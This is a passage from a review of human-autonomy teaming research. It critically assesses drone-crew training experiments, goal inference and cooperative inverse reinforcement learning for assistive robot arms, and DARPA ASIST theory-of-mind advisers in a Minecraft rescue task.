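Teams with the software pilot scored about as well on missions as teams of beginners (the difference was not significant), but they dealt with each target more slowly. The experimenter's teams did best on both measures. Their odds of successfully handling a surprise, such as a new target in the middle of a mission, were about four times those of the beginners' teams.

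Cooke attributes much of this to entrainment, in which team members come to match one another in what they communicate and when. On this account, people who work with a pilot that rarely offers information begin to offer less themselves, while a pilot who keeps information moving leads them to offer more.

The message counts are weaker evidence for this than they seem. They are totals for the whole team, including the pilot, so a quiet pilot lowers them even if the two people share just as much. Cooke and colleagues also describe the software pilot's teams as requesting information more than they sent it, yet those teams sent about 15 status updates per mission and asked fewer than six questions about status. The change over time is better evidence. Questions became rarer with experience in the other teams, presumably because people learned what their teammates would need, but not in the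 teams with the software pilot.

Pilot skill could also explain the experimenter's results, because a skilled pilot can raise a team's score even if nobody copies the pilot's habits. A better test would vary the pilot's behaviour only during training, then give every team the same pilot to see whether their scores still differ.

### Training for two kinds of failure

Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) ran a test of this kind, described in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*. They built on an earlier experiment in which 22 teams faced planned failures over ten missions. According to Cooke's slides, those teams overcame 65% of equipment failures and 64% of the AI pilot's failures. As the missions went on, they got better at overcoming equipment failures and worse at overcoming the pilot's. *Understanding the role of trust in human-autonomy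 teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2019) reported that the teams' trust in the pilot also declined and was lowest in the teams that performed worst.

Johnson and colleagues compared the three most effective teams from an earlier experiment with the three least effective. Equipment failures seemed to require people to share information quickly. When the AI pilot failed, people had to notice the mistake and keep trying to correct it without giving up on the pilot. The researchers designed one kind of training for each problem.

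Sixty people took part in 30 teams, each with a navigator and a photographer. The experimenters told everyone that the pilot was a computer program with limited language. In fact, an experimenter in another room flew the drone and typed the pilot's messages from a script, which made this a Wizard of Oz study. Ten teams received each kind of training, and every team began with 30 minutes of slides and a 40-minute practice mission.

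In *coordination training*, the slides explained what information each teammate could see and encouraged people to pass on the essentials. During the practice mission, the pilot waited 20 seconds before sending information or asking for something missing, such as a speed limit the navigator had forgotten to give. In the other groups it waited 60 seconds.

In *calibration training*, participants saw slides that described the pilot as "still in development", prone to mistakes, and requiring persistence to work with. During practice the pilot replied slowly, and a researcher prompted participants to resend their message because the pilot might be malfunctioning. The remaining ten teams, the control group, learned the basic task and practised with the 60-second pilot.

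All the teams then flew five missions. The first had no planned failures, and each of the others had two.

| Mission | What went wrong | Type | What the team had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The photographer's screen lost its flight data | Equipment | Send the data from another workstation |
| 2 | The pilot kept asking for information it had already received | Pilot | Repeat the correct information until the pilot understood |
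| 3 | The pilot's screen lost its flight data | Equipment | Send the data from another workstation |
| 3 | The pilot used the wrong speed and altitude | Pilot | Repeat the correct information until the pilot understood |
| 4 | The pilot lost some flight data and left a target too early | Both (left out of the analysis) | Send the data and correct the pilot |
| 4 | The photographer could not send messages to the pilot | Equipment | Send them through the navigator |
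| 5 | All the participants' screens shut down one after another | Equipment | Agree on the camera and flight settings early |
| 5 | A simulated hijacker sent the drone towards an enemy waypoint while the pilot's messages said all was well | Pilot | Alert an intelligence contact and get back on course |

To overcome a failure, a team had to get a good photo of the affected target within a time limit, usually seven minutes.

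### The anticipation ratio

Two experimenters sorted the teams' messages as they came in. Status updates, suggestions and plans counted as information sent. Questions about a teammate's status and repeated requests counted as information requested. The anticipation ratio is the first total divided by the second:

anticipation ratio = information sent ÷ information requested

Suppose a team sends 30 such messages and makes 20 requests in a mission, giving a ratio of 30/20, or 1.5. If it later sends 36 and makes 18 requests, the ratio rises to 2. A high ratio suggests that people know what their teammates will need and supply it before anyone asks.

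The ratio can be high because team members have stopped asking questions they should have asked. A team that sends 30 messages and makes only 10 requests has a ratio of 3, whatever the reason for the few requests. The ratio also does not measure whether the information was correct.

*Communication Strategies in Human-Autonomy Teams During Technological Failures* (2024), which analyses the earlier 22-team experiment, gives a good reason for caution about judging teams by the ratio of information sent to information requested. When the pilot failed, the best-performing teams increased the information they sent from 1.18 to 2.04 messages a minute. They also, sensibly, doubled their requests, from 0.81 to 1.63 a minute, so the ratio of these averages fell from about 1.5 to 1.3.

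### What the training changed

Each p-value below comes from a test across all three groups.

| Outcome | Result | p |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot failures overcome | Coordination training better than control | 0.036 |
| Equipment failures overcome | No significant difference | 0.853 |
| Target processing efficiency | Coordination training better than control | 0.041 |
| Anticipation ratio | Coordination training higher than both other groups | 0.016 |
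| Agreement with "I trusted the pilot", first to last mission | Held steady after calibration training, and ended higher than in both other groups | 0.005 |
| Longer trust questionnaire, first to last mission | No significant difference | 0.214 |

Both of Johnson and colleagues' main predictions about failures were wrong. They expected coordination training to help with equipment failures, but it helped with the AI pilot's failures instead. Calibration training, which they expected to help with the pilot's failures, did not improve performance on any measure.

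Their explanation for the first surprise is that coordination training made people quicker at the normal loop but gave them no practice at leaving it. When the photographer's link to the pilot is cut, the team needs a detour, which crews rehearse in perturbation training but this team had not. But when the pilot misunderstands something, people can often fix the problem by sending the usual information again, and a team in the habit of sharing early will probably do that sooner.

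This explanation is plausible for the broken link. It is less convincing for the two failures in which a screen lost its flight data, because the fix was for a teammate to send the missing numbers, and sharing information promptly should have helped with that.

The effect on communication may also have been short-lived. *Training and Verbal Communications in Human-Autonomy Teaming under Degraded Conditions* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2020) reported that teams with coordination training sent more information than the others, but that the difference seemed to shrink over time. All three groups made about the same number of requests. The later paper found no significant change in the gap between the groups' anticipation ratios, but its whole experiment took about seven hours, and nobody tested whether the habit lasted until the next day.

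### Trust that did not fall

Calibration training was meant to give people realistic expectations, so that a mistake by the pilot would not destroy their trust. As intended, agreement with "I trusted the pilot" stayed about the same from the first mission to the last. The longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, integrity and benevolence showed no such effect.

A steady score does not show that people's trust was well calibrated. Every team experienced the same planned pilot failures after the first questionnaire. People whose trust then fell may have been learning from those failures, while people who had heard that the pilot made mistakes may have already expected them. The experimenters could have tested which group was better calibrated by asking people to predict how often the pilot would get something right and comparing their predictions with what it did.

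The task also gave people little use for an accurate judgement of how far to trust the AI pilot. Only the pilot could fly the drone, so when it failed, the others could only keep working with it or give up on the target. Johnson and colleagues suggest that calibrated trust might matter more where people have another way to do the job. A Patriot crew, for instance, can refuse to fire on a doubtful track. The experiment therefore does not show that calibration training is useless for people who must decide when to rely on a machine.

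### How strong the evidence is

Each group had only ten teams, and the failure scores rest on especially few observations. There were three pilot failures, so each group had at most 30 chances to overcome one. Each group had at most 40 chances to overcome an equipment failure, which is too few to rule out a modest benefit.

The researchers compared pairs of groups using Fisher's least significant difference, which does not adjust for the number of comparisons. They argue that with three groups it still controls the risk of a false positive. That is reasonable for any single outcome, but they tested six. If the training had no effect and the six tests were independent, the chance of at least one result below 0.05 would be about 26%. A strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.008, and only the single trust question would pass. Such a correction is probably too harsh here, because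 the outcomes are related and the researchers had predicted some of the results. They had not predicted the benefit for pilot failures, though, so that finding in particular needs a new experiment to confirm it.

Two of the tests also have technical problems. The test for target processing efficiency treats each target as a separate piece of evidence. But each team could photograph up to 59 targets, and a fast team will tend to be fast at most of them, so these are far from 59 independent tests of the training. The degrees of freedom reported for the anticipation ratio, which depend on the number of teams, would fit 33 teams instead of 30, though this may be only a misprint.

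Even if the benefits are real, entrainment may not be the cause. Coordination training combined a faster pilot with slides that encouraged people to share information, and the slides alone might have been enough. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving some teams the information-sharing slides with the 60-second pilot and others the ordinary slides with the 20-second pilot. This matters in practice because adding a few slides is much cheaper than reprogramming a machine.

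In *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*, Grimm, Gorman and colleagues (2023) reanalysed data from 29 of the experiment's 30 teams. They tracked the messages, the controls and the drone second by second and measured how varied the activity became when something failed. Activity was more varied during failures than in routine flying, but the kind of training made no significant difference to this. They also looked at whether teams that adjusted faster performed better. The links differed between the training groups, but not in the pattern they had predicted, and they call these effects "hard to predict". The reanalysis gives the original explanation little support, though it is not an independent check on the training because it uses the same teams.

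### What a hidden person can stand in for

In the Wizard of Oz method, a person behind the scenes plays the AI pilot. That person can misunderstand a message in exactly the same way for 30 teams, at the same point in the mission, and then recover when somebody sends the right correction, which would be hard to program. Researchers can also try out a way of communicating before anyone spends years programming it.

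But the method depends on what people believe about their teammate. In an experiment with 20 all-human teams, Cooke and colleagues told half of the teams that the pilot was a remote human and the other half that it was synthetic. People who thought the pilot was synthetic gave more suggestions and liked the pilot more, and in later missions they gave more positive feedback and reported a lower workload. The two groups of teams performed about equally well, with average scores of 256 and 259. This response to the label helps a Wizard of Oz study, but a participant who begins to suspect that the pilot is human may start to behave differently halfway through.

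The experimenters could also have influenced the results unintentionally. Whoever played the pilot had to use a different script for each kind of practice mission, so they probably knew which training a team had received. A strict script limits how much this knowledge can affect later replies, but people sometimes send messages that the script doesn't cover.

The bigger limitation is that each failure had a known remedy, and the simulated pilot accepted the correction once people provided it. A real system may keep making the same mistake whatever its teammates write, or may appear to accept a correction but not apply it. The simulated pilot also did not learn from one mission to the next.

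The simulated pilot was also modelled on software from the early 2010s. A pilot built on a current language model could probably cope with a misspelled waypoint and would not need its teammates to copy sample messages. Making such a pilot share information early should be fairly easy, but it might send so many updates that the photographer misses the important one, even as those updates improve the anticipation ratio.

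### Combat vehicles and a working AI aircraft

Research with a different task raises similar doubts about how far such training carries over. Kim (2021), in *Team Situation Awareness in Next Generation Combat Vehicle*, studied 22 teams in a simulation of future US Army vehicles. Each team had three human crew members and two remote combat vehicles. Some teams received a detailed list of each person's tasks. The others received only a brief description of the mission and the area where they could safely move, and had to discuss and decide who would do what. Kim expected this discussion to give them better situation awareness.

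The teams with detailed instructions did better with artillery calls on a measure of whether the people who need to know about an event notice it and respond together. The two groups did not differ significantly on the same measure for planned disruptions, on map accuracy or on freeze-probe questions. One difference among several measures is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the idea that clear procedures help with some events and do little for surprises. Kim's thesis is about the three people's awareness, so it does not show whether the vehicles' information about the situation was compatible with theirs.

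Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of the hidden person in *Model Cards for AI Teammates* by using a working AI aircraft that followed fixed rules and did not use a language model. Sixty people each flew their own aircraft alongside it in a computer game, identifying targets and any weapons the targets carried. One group first read a six-page description of how the AI aircraft worked, a second had a practice round with it, and a third did neither. Everyone then played four rounds of four minutes.

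Both kinds of preparation helped people develop sophisticated team strategies sooner. Those who had read the description adopted them fastest but became cautious, which kept them from high scores. People who had practised with the aircraft learned much of the same information by watching it and were more willing to experiment, though they felt they understood less about how it worked. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documents, structured practice and free exploration.

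This suggests a possible weakness in calibration training, which is that telling people about a machine's limits can make them too careful. Johnson and colleagues' task could not have revealed this, because the crew could not fly the drone without the pilot. In Bowers and colleagues' game, people could take over the AI aircraft's route or give it the more dangerous work, so their view of it affected what they did. But they controlled it by clicking buttons and points on a map. It could not ask them for a missing number or offer one early, so the game could not test whether people pick up a working machine's communication habits.

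## Robots that work out which goal their operator has

The drone crews all knew that their goal was a good photograph, but a robot arm's software may have to infer which object on the table its operator wants from joystick input alone. The screw-drilling robot that learned by swapping roles recorded its partner's actions but not the reasons for them. Goal inference aims to estimate those reasons so that the robot can help with the rest of the movement.

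People with limited use of their hands steer robot arms with a joystick to eat or pick things up. This is slow because the joystick controls only two of the hand's six directions of movement and rotation at a time, so the user has to keep switching modes. In shared autonomy, software adds movements to the user's. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) describes software that starts to help before it has determined which object the user wants.

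*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) gives two reasons for a robot to infer the user's goal instead of having the user name the object. Some goals are hard to put into words, such as exactly where to set something down. The paper also cites research suggesting that people collaborate less well when they have to spell everything out.

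### From a push on the joystick to a probable goal

The software keeps a probability for each goal on its list and updates it after every push using Bayes' rule:

P(g | u) = P(u | g) P(g) / Σ P(u | g′) P(g′)

Here P(g) is the probability of goal g before the push, and P(u | g) is the chance that someone with that goal would make push u. The sum runs over all the goals on the list, so the new probabilities add up to 1.

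Suppose an operator wants one of two cups, each equally likely at first. An operator who wants the left cup pushes left 75% of the time, and one who wants the right cup pushes left 25% of the time. After one left push, the probability that the operator wants the left cup is 0.75 × 0.5 / (0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5), or 0.75. A second left push raises it to 0.90 and a third to 0.96. Each left push triples the odds, from 1:1 to 3:1, 9:1 and 27:1.

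The 75% comes from a model of how people behave. The usual model, called Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is how good the action is for the person's goal and β is how consistently people choose the better action. If Q is 1.1 higher for pushing towards the wanted cup than for pushing away from it, a β of 1 gives 75%. A β of 2 gives 90%, and a β of 0 gives 50%, which means the pushes don't show which cup the person wants.

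If the robot assumed that its operator never pushed the wrong way, a single slip of the thumb would permanently rule out the right goal. With a β of 1, a slip after three correct pushes only lowers that goal's probability from 0.96 to 0.90.

Javdani and colleagues use a version of this model in which a sequence of pushes becomes exponentially less likely as its cost rises. They calculate the probabilities from the user's pushes and leave out the movement the software adds. Otherwise, if the software moved the arm towards the left cup, it would count that movement as evidence that the user wanted it.

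### Helping before the robot is certain

Many earlier systems first predicted a single goal and then helped the user reach it, often giving more help as their confidence rose. On a crowded table, such a system may not be confident of the goal until the user has nearly finished. Javdani and colleagues instead score each possible movement against every goal, weight the scores by the goals' probabilities and choose the movement with the best total.

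Suppose both cups are ahead of the robot's hand. Moving forward saves 2 seconds whichever cup the user wants. Moving left saves 3 seconds if the user wants the left cup and wastes 3 seconds if they don't. If the probability that the user wants the left cup is 0.5, moving left saves nothing on average, so the arm moves forward. At 0.75, moving left would save 1.5 seconds on average, still less than the 2 seconds from moving forward. At 0.90 it would save 2.4 seconds, so the arm turns left after the second push.

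Finding the best plan is too slow, because the software would have to consider everything it might learn later. Javdani and colleagues use a shortcut called hindsight optimisation, which assumes the goal will become known at the next moment, so the arm never moves just to see how the user reacts. They think this suits the task because the user is constantly providing information anyway and would probably find it frustrating to be queried for answers.

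### What users gained and what they preferred

Ten people with experience in robotics tried this method and an older one that blended the user's movements with help towards the most likely goal. They used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, doing each task once with each method. With the new method, they were faster (p = 0.006) and moved the joysticks less (p = 0.021).

But they tended to prefer the older method, blending. The average was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer blending) to 7 (strongly prefer the new method). With ten people, this preference was not statistically significant, though they did feel significantly more in control with blending. One person complained that the new method seemed to have "a mind of its own".

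The 2017 paper adds a harder task, in which 23 people used a robot arm to spear one of three bites of food. With the new method, they speared the bite they wanted more often, and faster, than with blending or with no help. This time they ranked the new method above blending, although they again felt less in control. The hardest part was turning the fork downwards at the start, when the blending software had not yet identified the goal. Blending helped only 31% of the time, on average.

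A fully automatic arm was even faster, but it chose the bite itself, and one user objected that it had ignored the marshmallow they wanted.

People seem to accept less control when the help comes at the point where they need it. The two studies also differed in their participants and joysticks, so task difficulty may not be the whole explanation. Practice may also matter, since one person in the first study initially disliked the new method but "began to prefer it slightly after learning its behavior". Participants were only required to practice grasping each object once with each method.

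The feeding study also found a problem that inferring the right goal does not fix. When the camera gave the wrong position for a bite, the arm kept pulling the fork back to that position while the user tried to correct it.

### When both are paid by what the person wants

Javdani and colleagues assume that people steer as if the robot were not helping. But some of their participants who liked the new method let the arm move mostly on its own and steered only to correct it.

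Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) drop this assumption in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. The cooperative version is a game in which a person and a robot both receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where s is the state of the world, aᴴ and aᴿ are the person's and the robot's actions, and θ describes what the person wants. Only the person knows θ, so the robot starts with probabilities for the possible values of θ. The robot is meant to help satisfy the person's desires rather than acquire them, so if it sees someone make coffee every morning, it should learn to bring coffee, not to want some.

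In one example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The reward is θ for each paperclip and 1 − θ for each staple. The person goes first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

A person with a θ of 0.49 very slightly prefers staples. Two staples earn 1.02, while one of each earns 1.00. If she makes two staples, the robot concludes that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot concludes that she values both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each earns 0.02 less on her own turn but raises the total from 46.92 to 51. In the best solution, anyone with a θ between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55) makes one of each.

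The robot gains by watching because its reward also depends on θ. If all values of θ are equally likely and it sees nothing, its best choice is to make 50 of each, worth 50. Watching a person, even one who is not trying to teach, raises the average value of its output to 67.5. If the robot could not watch but could ask for θ, asking would be worthwhile as long as the penalty for asking was less than about 18.

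Averaged over all values of θ, teaching adds much less in this example. It raises the combined reward only from 69.0 to about 69.3, because few people are so nearly indifferent. The example proves that acting efficiently is not always the best way to be understood, but it does not prove that teaching usually matters much. A simulation with 500 random sets of preferences gives stronger support for teaching. The robot learned more from a route that visited several valuable places than from one that went straight to the best place and stayed there. However, software played the person, so the simulation does not show how well people teach.

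### A robot that does not expect to be taught

A robot that ignores the possibility of teaching sometimes cannot be corrected at all. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot building one of two shapes from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top.

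The person wants A and puts a block at the side. Someone who wants A would always do this, and someone who wants B would do it half the time. If the robot started with a probability of 0.2 for A, its probability rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 0.33. B is still more likely, so the robot puts its block on top and completes B. If the person had put the first block on top, the robot would have added one at the side and also completed B. Whenever the robot's initial probability for A is below one third, the person cannot get A.

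Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's remedy is a robot that assumes people choose their actions partly to inform it. Someone who wants B can show this with no extra effort by putting the block on top. If the person puts the block at the side instead, the robot concludes that they want A and completes A, however unlikely it seemed at first.

This gives the person control only if they know the convention. Someone who wants B and puts the first block at the side without knowing the convention will now get A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that such a robot at least responds more to what people do, even if its model of them is inaccurate. Their evidence comes from mathematics and simulated players, so it doesn't show how often people would learn the convention by themselves.

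### When people do not behave like the model

The usual model treats human errors as random, but people often repeat the same error. A user who has forgotten which mode the joystick is in may push the wrong way three times in a row, and the software will then give the wrong cup a probability of 0.96.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, tested models of people in a version of the building game Minecraft. A player builds a house from a plan that the software assistant cannot see. The plan is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities, compared with fewer than 20 goals in earlier work of this kind. People working alone finished about 80% of a house in ten minutes. A model trained only to maximise reward finished 99% but predicted people's actions poorly. A model that imitated recorded players predicted them well but finished only 41%, apparently because small errors built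 up. A model that combined imitation with planning predicted people nearly as well and finished 75%.

Laidlaw and colleagues used this combined model to train their assistant. People needed significantly fewer building actions with its help than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. The assistant also learned from corrections. After a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them. So a robot can do useful work with an imperfect model of people, as long as the model resembles them closely enough.

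Another remedy keeps the usual model but gives less weight to some behaviour. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which covers learning from people's choices between AI outputs, proposes lowering β where a known bias is likely to distort the choice. The robot arm's software could also lower β just after a change of mode. *More Than Irrational* (2025) instead models people as choosing sensibly with limited memory and mistaken beliefs, so the software has to infer what they believe as well as what they want. Its method recovered the memory limits of simulated users but has not yet been tested on real ones.

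### When the goal is not on the list

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the goals on the list. If the user wants a napkin behind the left cup but the list contains only cups, three pushes to the left still give the left cup a probability of 0.96. Further pushes to the left raise that probability, even though the cup is the wrong goal.

A robot can stop helping when the person's actions are unlikely under every goal on its list. This would detect a user who reaches for a shelf behind the arm, but not one who reaches for the napkin, because those pushes are also consistent with reaching for the left cup.

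Recent systems are therefore designed to avoid a fixed list. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), which also concerns arms steered by joystick, has the robot find the likely goals in the current scene. *GUIDER* (2026) calculates probabilities for all the feasible grasps, and separate software determines how to help. This separation is useful because waiting can be better than helping even when the robot has a good guess.

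The robot can also check its guess with the user. *I See What You Want* (2026) describes a system called CASPER, which infers a skill and an object from video of the user's steering and asks for confirmation before carrying out the skill. This lets the user reject the guess, but it also interrupts them. The paper also points out that the same action can serve different goals. Someone may lift a cup to drink from it or to clear the table, so recognising the lift is not enough to know where the cup should go.

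A user can use language to name a goal that the designers never listed. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest, but have not yet tried, training chat assistants in games like theirs, with messages as the moves. An assistant rewarded for completing the user's actual task would have a reason to ask for clarification when a request was unclear.

### When the goal changes midway

Javdani and colleagues also assume that the goal stays fixed. If the user of the two-cup system pushes left ten times and then decides on the right-hand cup, it takes ten pushes to the right to bring the probabilities back to 0.5. Software that assumes a 5% chance of the goal changing before each push would favour the right-hand cup after three.

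*GUIDER 2.0* (2026) adds a neural network that uses the user's recent movements to detect when they have changed goals. On test data, it detected 96.9% of changes in where the user was steering the robot and 99.1% of changes in which object the user was reaching for, within half a second. In 20 recorded episodes with a real robot, the new version settled on the correct prediction 1.73 seconds earlier on average. These detection rates don't measure false alarms, which would make the arm hesitate when the user had not changed goals.

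Sometimes the user's next few actions fit both the old goal and the new one. The robot in *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) then helps in a way that encourages the user to do something that shows which goal they have. In a kitchen, for instance, it might fetch an ingredient common to both recipes, so that the cook's next step shows which one he is making. Hindsight optimisation does not seek information in this way. *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025) adds a check for misreadings, such as mistaking a hand moving near the robot's gripper for an offer to cooperate.

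Gaze can provide earlier evidence, since people often look at an object before they reach for it. But they also look at things they don't want, for example to avoid knocking them over. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso and colleagues, 2026) combines the operator's gaze with the arm's motion. The robot takes more control as the entropy of its goal probabilities falls. In the two-cup example, entropy falls from 1 bit at the start to about 0.2 after three pushes. Participants in the study reported feeling in control and having a low workload.

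### Showing the user what the robot has inferred

Even a correct guess is of limited use if the user doesn't know about it. The forward movement that lets Javdani and colleagues' arm help early suits both cups, so it doesn't show the user which one the software has rated more likely. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, make the arm's movements more revealing. Their software gives higher scores to movements that would be much more likely if the user wanted the inferred object than if the user wanted any other.

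In a simulation with 20 people and two objects close together, people using ordinary assistance correctly named the robot's guess about their goal in 54% of trials, hardly better than chance. When the robot moved in ways that revealed its guess, they named it correctly in at least 96% of trials, though some found the most exaggerated movements too assertive. Among another 15 people who used a real arm, revealing movements reduced joystick effort by 27% but made the task take 12% longer.

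Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. A revealing movement might help the user notice the mistake sooner. But the software also takes more control when it is confident, so the mistake might be harder to correct.

A display could show the goals directly. *Navigating Team Cognition* proposes a shared map of a team's goals, subgoals and progress that both people and machines can consult. The idea is untested, and someone steering a robot arm would have to look away from its hand to read the map.

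### What an operator can learn to do

An operator can make their goal easier to infer by starting with a movement that distinguishes it from the alternatives. If both cups are ahead, a forward push is equally likely for either, so each cup's probability stays at 0.5, while a push to the left raises the left cup's probability to 0.75. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect experienced users to start teaching the robot this way. In their simulations, teaching worked best when the robot expected people to be fairly consistent but not perfect. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. If it expects perfection, many preferences lead to the same ideal route, so a demonstration cannot show which one the person has.

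Operators also need to know which objects the software can recognise, so that they can switch off the help when they want something else. And they need to know that in both Liu's and Javdani's systems, letting go of the joystick doesn't stop the arm, as a beginner may expect it to. The arm keeps moving towards whatever the software has calculated to be a likely goal. A short exercise in which the arm reaches for the wrong cup would teach this safely and give operators practice in correcting the arm early.

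Some inputs take much more training. According to *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), electrical signals recorded through the skin from muscles or the brain become reliable only after extensive practice, and even then they carry little information. The person and the robot can also both learn over repeated tasks. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives procedures that a person and an assistant can each use to learn a nearly optimal way of signalling and responding, though a real person may not follow the procedure.

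The closest experimental evidence on training comes from Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They asked people to choose between pairs of routes in a simple delivery game, from which software would infer the value of each outcome. Some people learned to compare the points collected along each route, while others learned to compare how far each route fell short of the best possible play. Ten people in each group then judged 50 pairs. Both kinds of training brought people's choices closer to the rule the software assumed they followed, without changing what they were trying to achieve. But only the second kind helped the software learn values that more often led to good play.

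People trained in one game and then made choices in a different one. Only those who had learned to add up points still followed their rule significantly more closely than untrained people did. The other rule takes more mental effort, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning it along with a new game tired people out. For a robot arm, this favours teaching a few simple signals and practising them on the objects the operator will need to pick up.

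## Machines that track what their teammates know

A robot can infer a person's goal correctly and still fail to help, because people act on what they believe about the situation. Suppose a rescuer wants to reach a casualty at the far end of a corridor, and the ceiling has just collapsed halfway along it. The robot's scanner recorded the collapse, but the rescuer was in another room, so she sets off down the corridor. The robot's software must estimate what she has seen as well as what she wants to recognise that she needs a warning.

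Her false belief can also mislead software that infers goals. If the software assumes that she has the same map as the robot, it will treat her walk towards the blockage as evidence that she is not trying to reach the casualty, since nobody who knew about the fall would take that route to get there. The software might then infer that her goal is a storeroom near the corridor's entrance and send the robot to open the storeroom door.

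People avoid such mistakes through theory of mind, the ability to represent what someone else believes, knows and wants. Software with this ability has to store its own map separately from its estimate of the rescuer's map, then pick out the differences that affect what she is about to do.

### Guessing what a player has learned

Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST), a four-year programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, tested software that tracks what teammates know on people playing a search-and-rescue version of the video game Minecraft. The programme produced data from 1,160 games, according to ASU News' *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft* (2024). Aptima, a company that evaluated the software, illustrated the aim with two imaginary tools. One overwhelms rescuers with information, while the other monitors their communications to find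 out what they don't know and gives them only that information.

Earlier research had shown that software could predict some actions of other software. In *Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence in an Urban Search and Rescue Task Environment*, Freeman, Huang and colleagues (2021) asked whether it could also predict some of people's actions.

Huang (2023) describes the programme's first experiment, in which 57 people played alone. A yellow victim earned 30 points for 15 seconds of treatment and a green one earned 10 points for 7.5 seconds. Yellow victims therefore earned more points per second, but they died after five minutes. A third of the players learned about this trade-off and about a detection device that beeped once outside a room with only green victims and twice if there was a yellow one. Another third learned only about the trade-off, and the rest learned about neither. Players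 who learned about both averaged 398 points, compared with 342 for those who learned about neither.

Programs from three research groups had to infer which lessons each player had received and predict whether the player would rescue the victim in view. Three graduate students made the same judgments from video.

| Correct answers | Students | First program | Second program | Third program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
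| Which lessons the player had received (chance is 33%) | 61.7% | 74.7% | 64% | 80% |
| Whether the player would rescue the victim in view | 67.3% | 70.4% | 76% | 96% |

The programs had an advantage over the students because they received survey answers and a timestamped log of every action. The students watched each video once, as it played, and any victim they missed counted as a wrong prediction. The students may also have relied too much on what players said. Some players announced that they would save a yellow victim next, then stopped for a green one because it would be hard to find again.

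A correct prediction can also be based on a wrong idea of what the player knows. One player who had received neither lesson saved only yellow victims for the first five minutes. An observer concluded that this player had learned about the trade-off, but the player may only have noticed that yellow victims were about to die, which would also make the next rescue a yellow one.

### Advising a team of three

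*Individual and team profiling to support theory of mind* (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment in which software advised 84 teams. Another 14 teams had a human adviser and 15 had none.

Each team had a medic, an engineer and a transporter. Only the medic could tell what kind of injury a victim had, which determined where the victim had to go. The engineer cleared rubble and had a map of the rooms likely to collapse. The transporter moved fastest and could detect from outside whether a room contained a victim. Stabilising a critical victim took the medic and one other player. The players could talk and place markers, such as one for a dangerous room, that also appeared on a shared map.

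The teams played two 17-minute missions, with the first two minutes of each set aside for planning, according to *TRIBE* (2026), a later analysis of how these teams communicated. Fresh rubble fell during the first mission, and the shared map failed during the second.

Six research groups each built an adviser that could send messages but not move or rescue anybody. The advisers did not have every victim's location. They received each player's actions, field of view and markers, and used these to estimate what the player knew. For example, if the engineer's map showed a dangerous room and the medic had never seen or heard a warning about it, the medic probably didn't know it was dangerous. Some advisers used Bayesian methods to weigh several hypotheses about a player. Others used neural networks to fill in a map of what each player had probably learned.

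### Whether the advice improved scores

Bendell and colleagues compared teams that earlier tests and surveys had rated high for both the task and teamwork with teams rated low for both. Scores in the second mission did not differ significantly between teams with no adviser, a human adviser or a software adviser (p = 0.382). However, teams without an adviser lost more time to players getting trapped in collapsing rooms (p = 0.005).

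The weaker teams scored higher with a software adviser than with none, and gained about as much from it as from a human. The stronger teams may have done worse with software than with no adviser. This difference between weak and strong teams was significant (p = 0.019), but it depends on very few teams, because only 15 in the experiment had no adviser and not all of those were especially weak or strong.

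Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues, who built one of the advisers, report in *Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions* (2023) that across the programme's full set of experiments, teams with a human adviser did not perform significantly better than teams with none. So the software's failure to raise the average score is weak evidence about how well it tracked the players. Perhaps no adviser had much to add, or there were too few teams to detect a benefit.

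Teams with Pynadath and colleagues' own adviser had the lowest scores, although they had also tended to do worse on earlier tests of game skill. This adviser intervened less than any other. When it pointed out that a player was ignoring a teammate's requests, this happened less often afterward in 12 of 18 trials. If the message had no effect and a rise was as likely as a fall, a result at least that good would happen about 12% of the time. A more general reminder to help a player with many unanswered requests was followed by an improvement in only 2 of 20 trials.

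In *Interventions by Artificial Socially Intelligent Agents in Collaborative Environments* (2023), Bendell, Williams and colleagues examined 2,067 of the advisers' messages from 232 missions, about nine per mission. In some messages, the advisers told a player what a teammate seemed to need or be doing. Others could have been sent to any team, such as the most common motivational message, "Keep going! Do your best teamwork."

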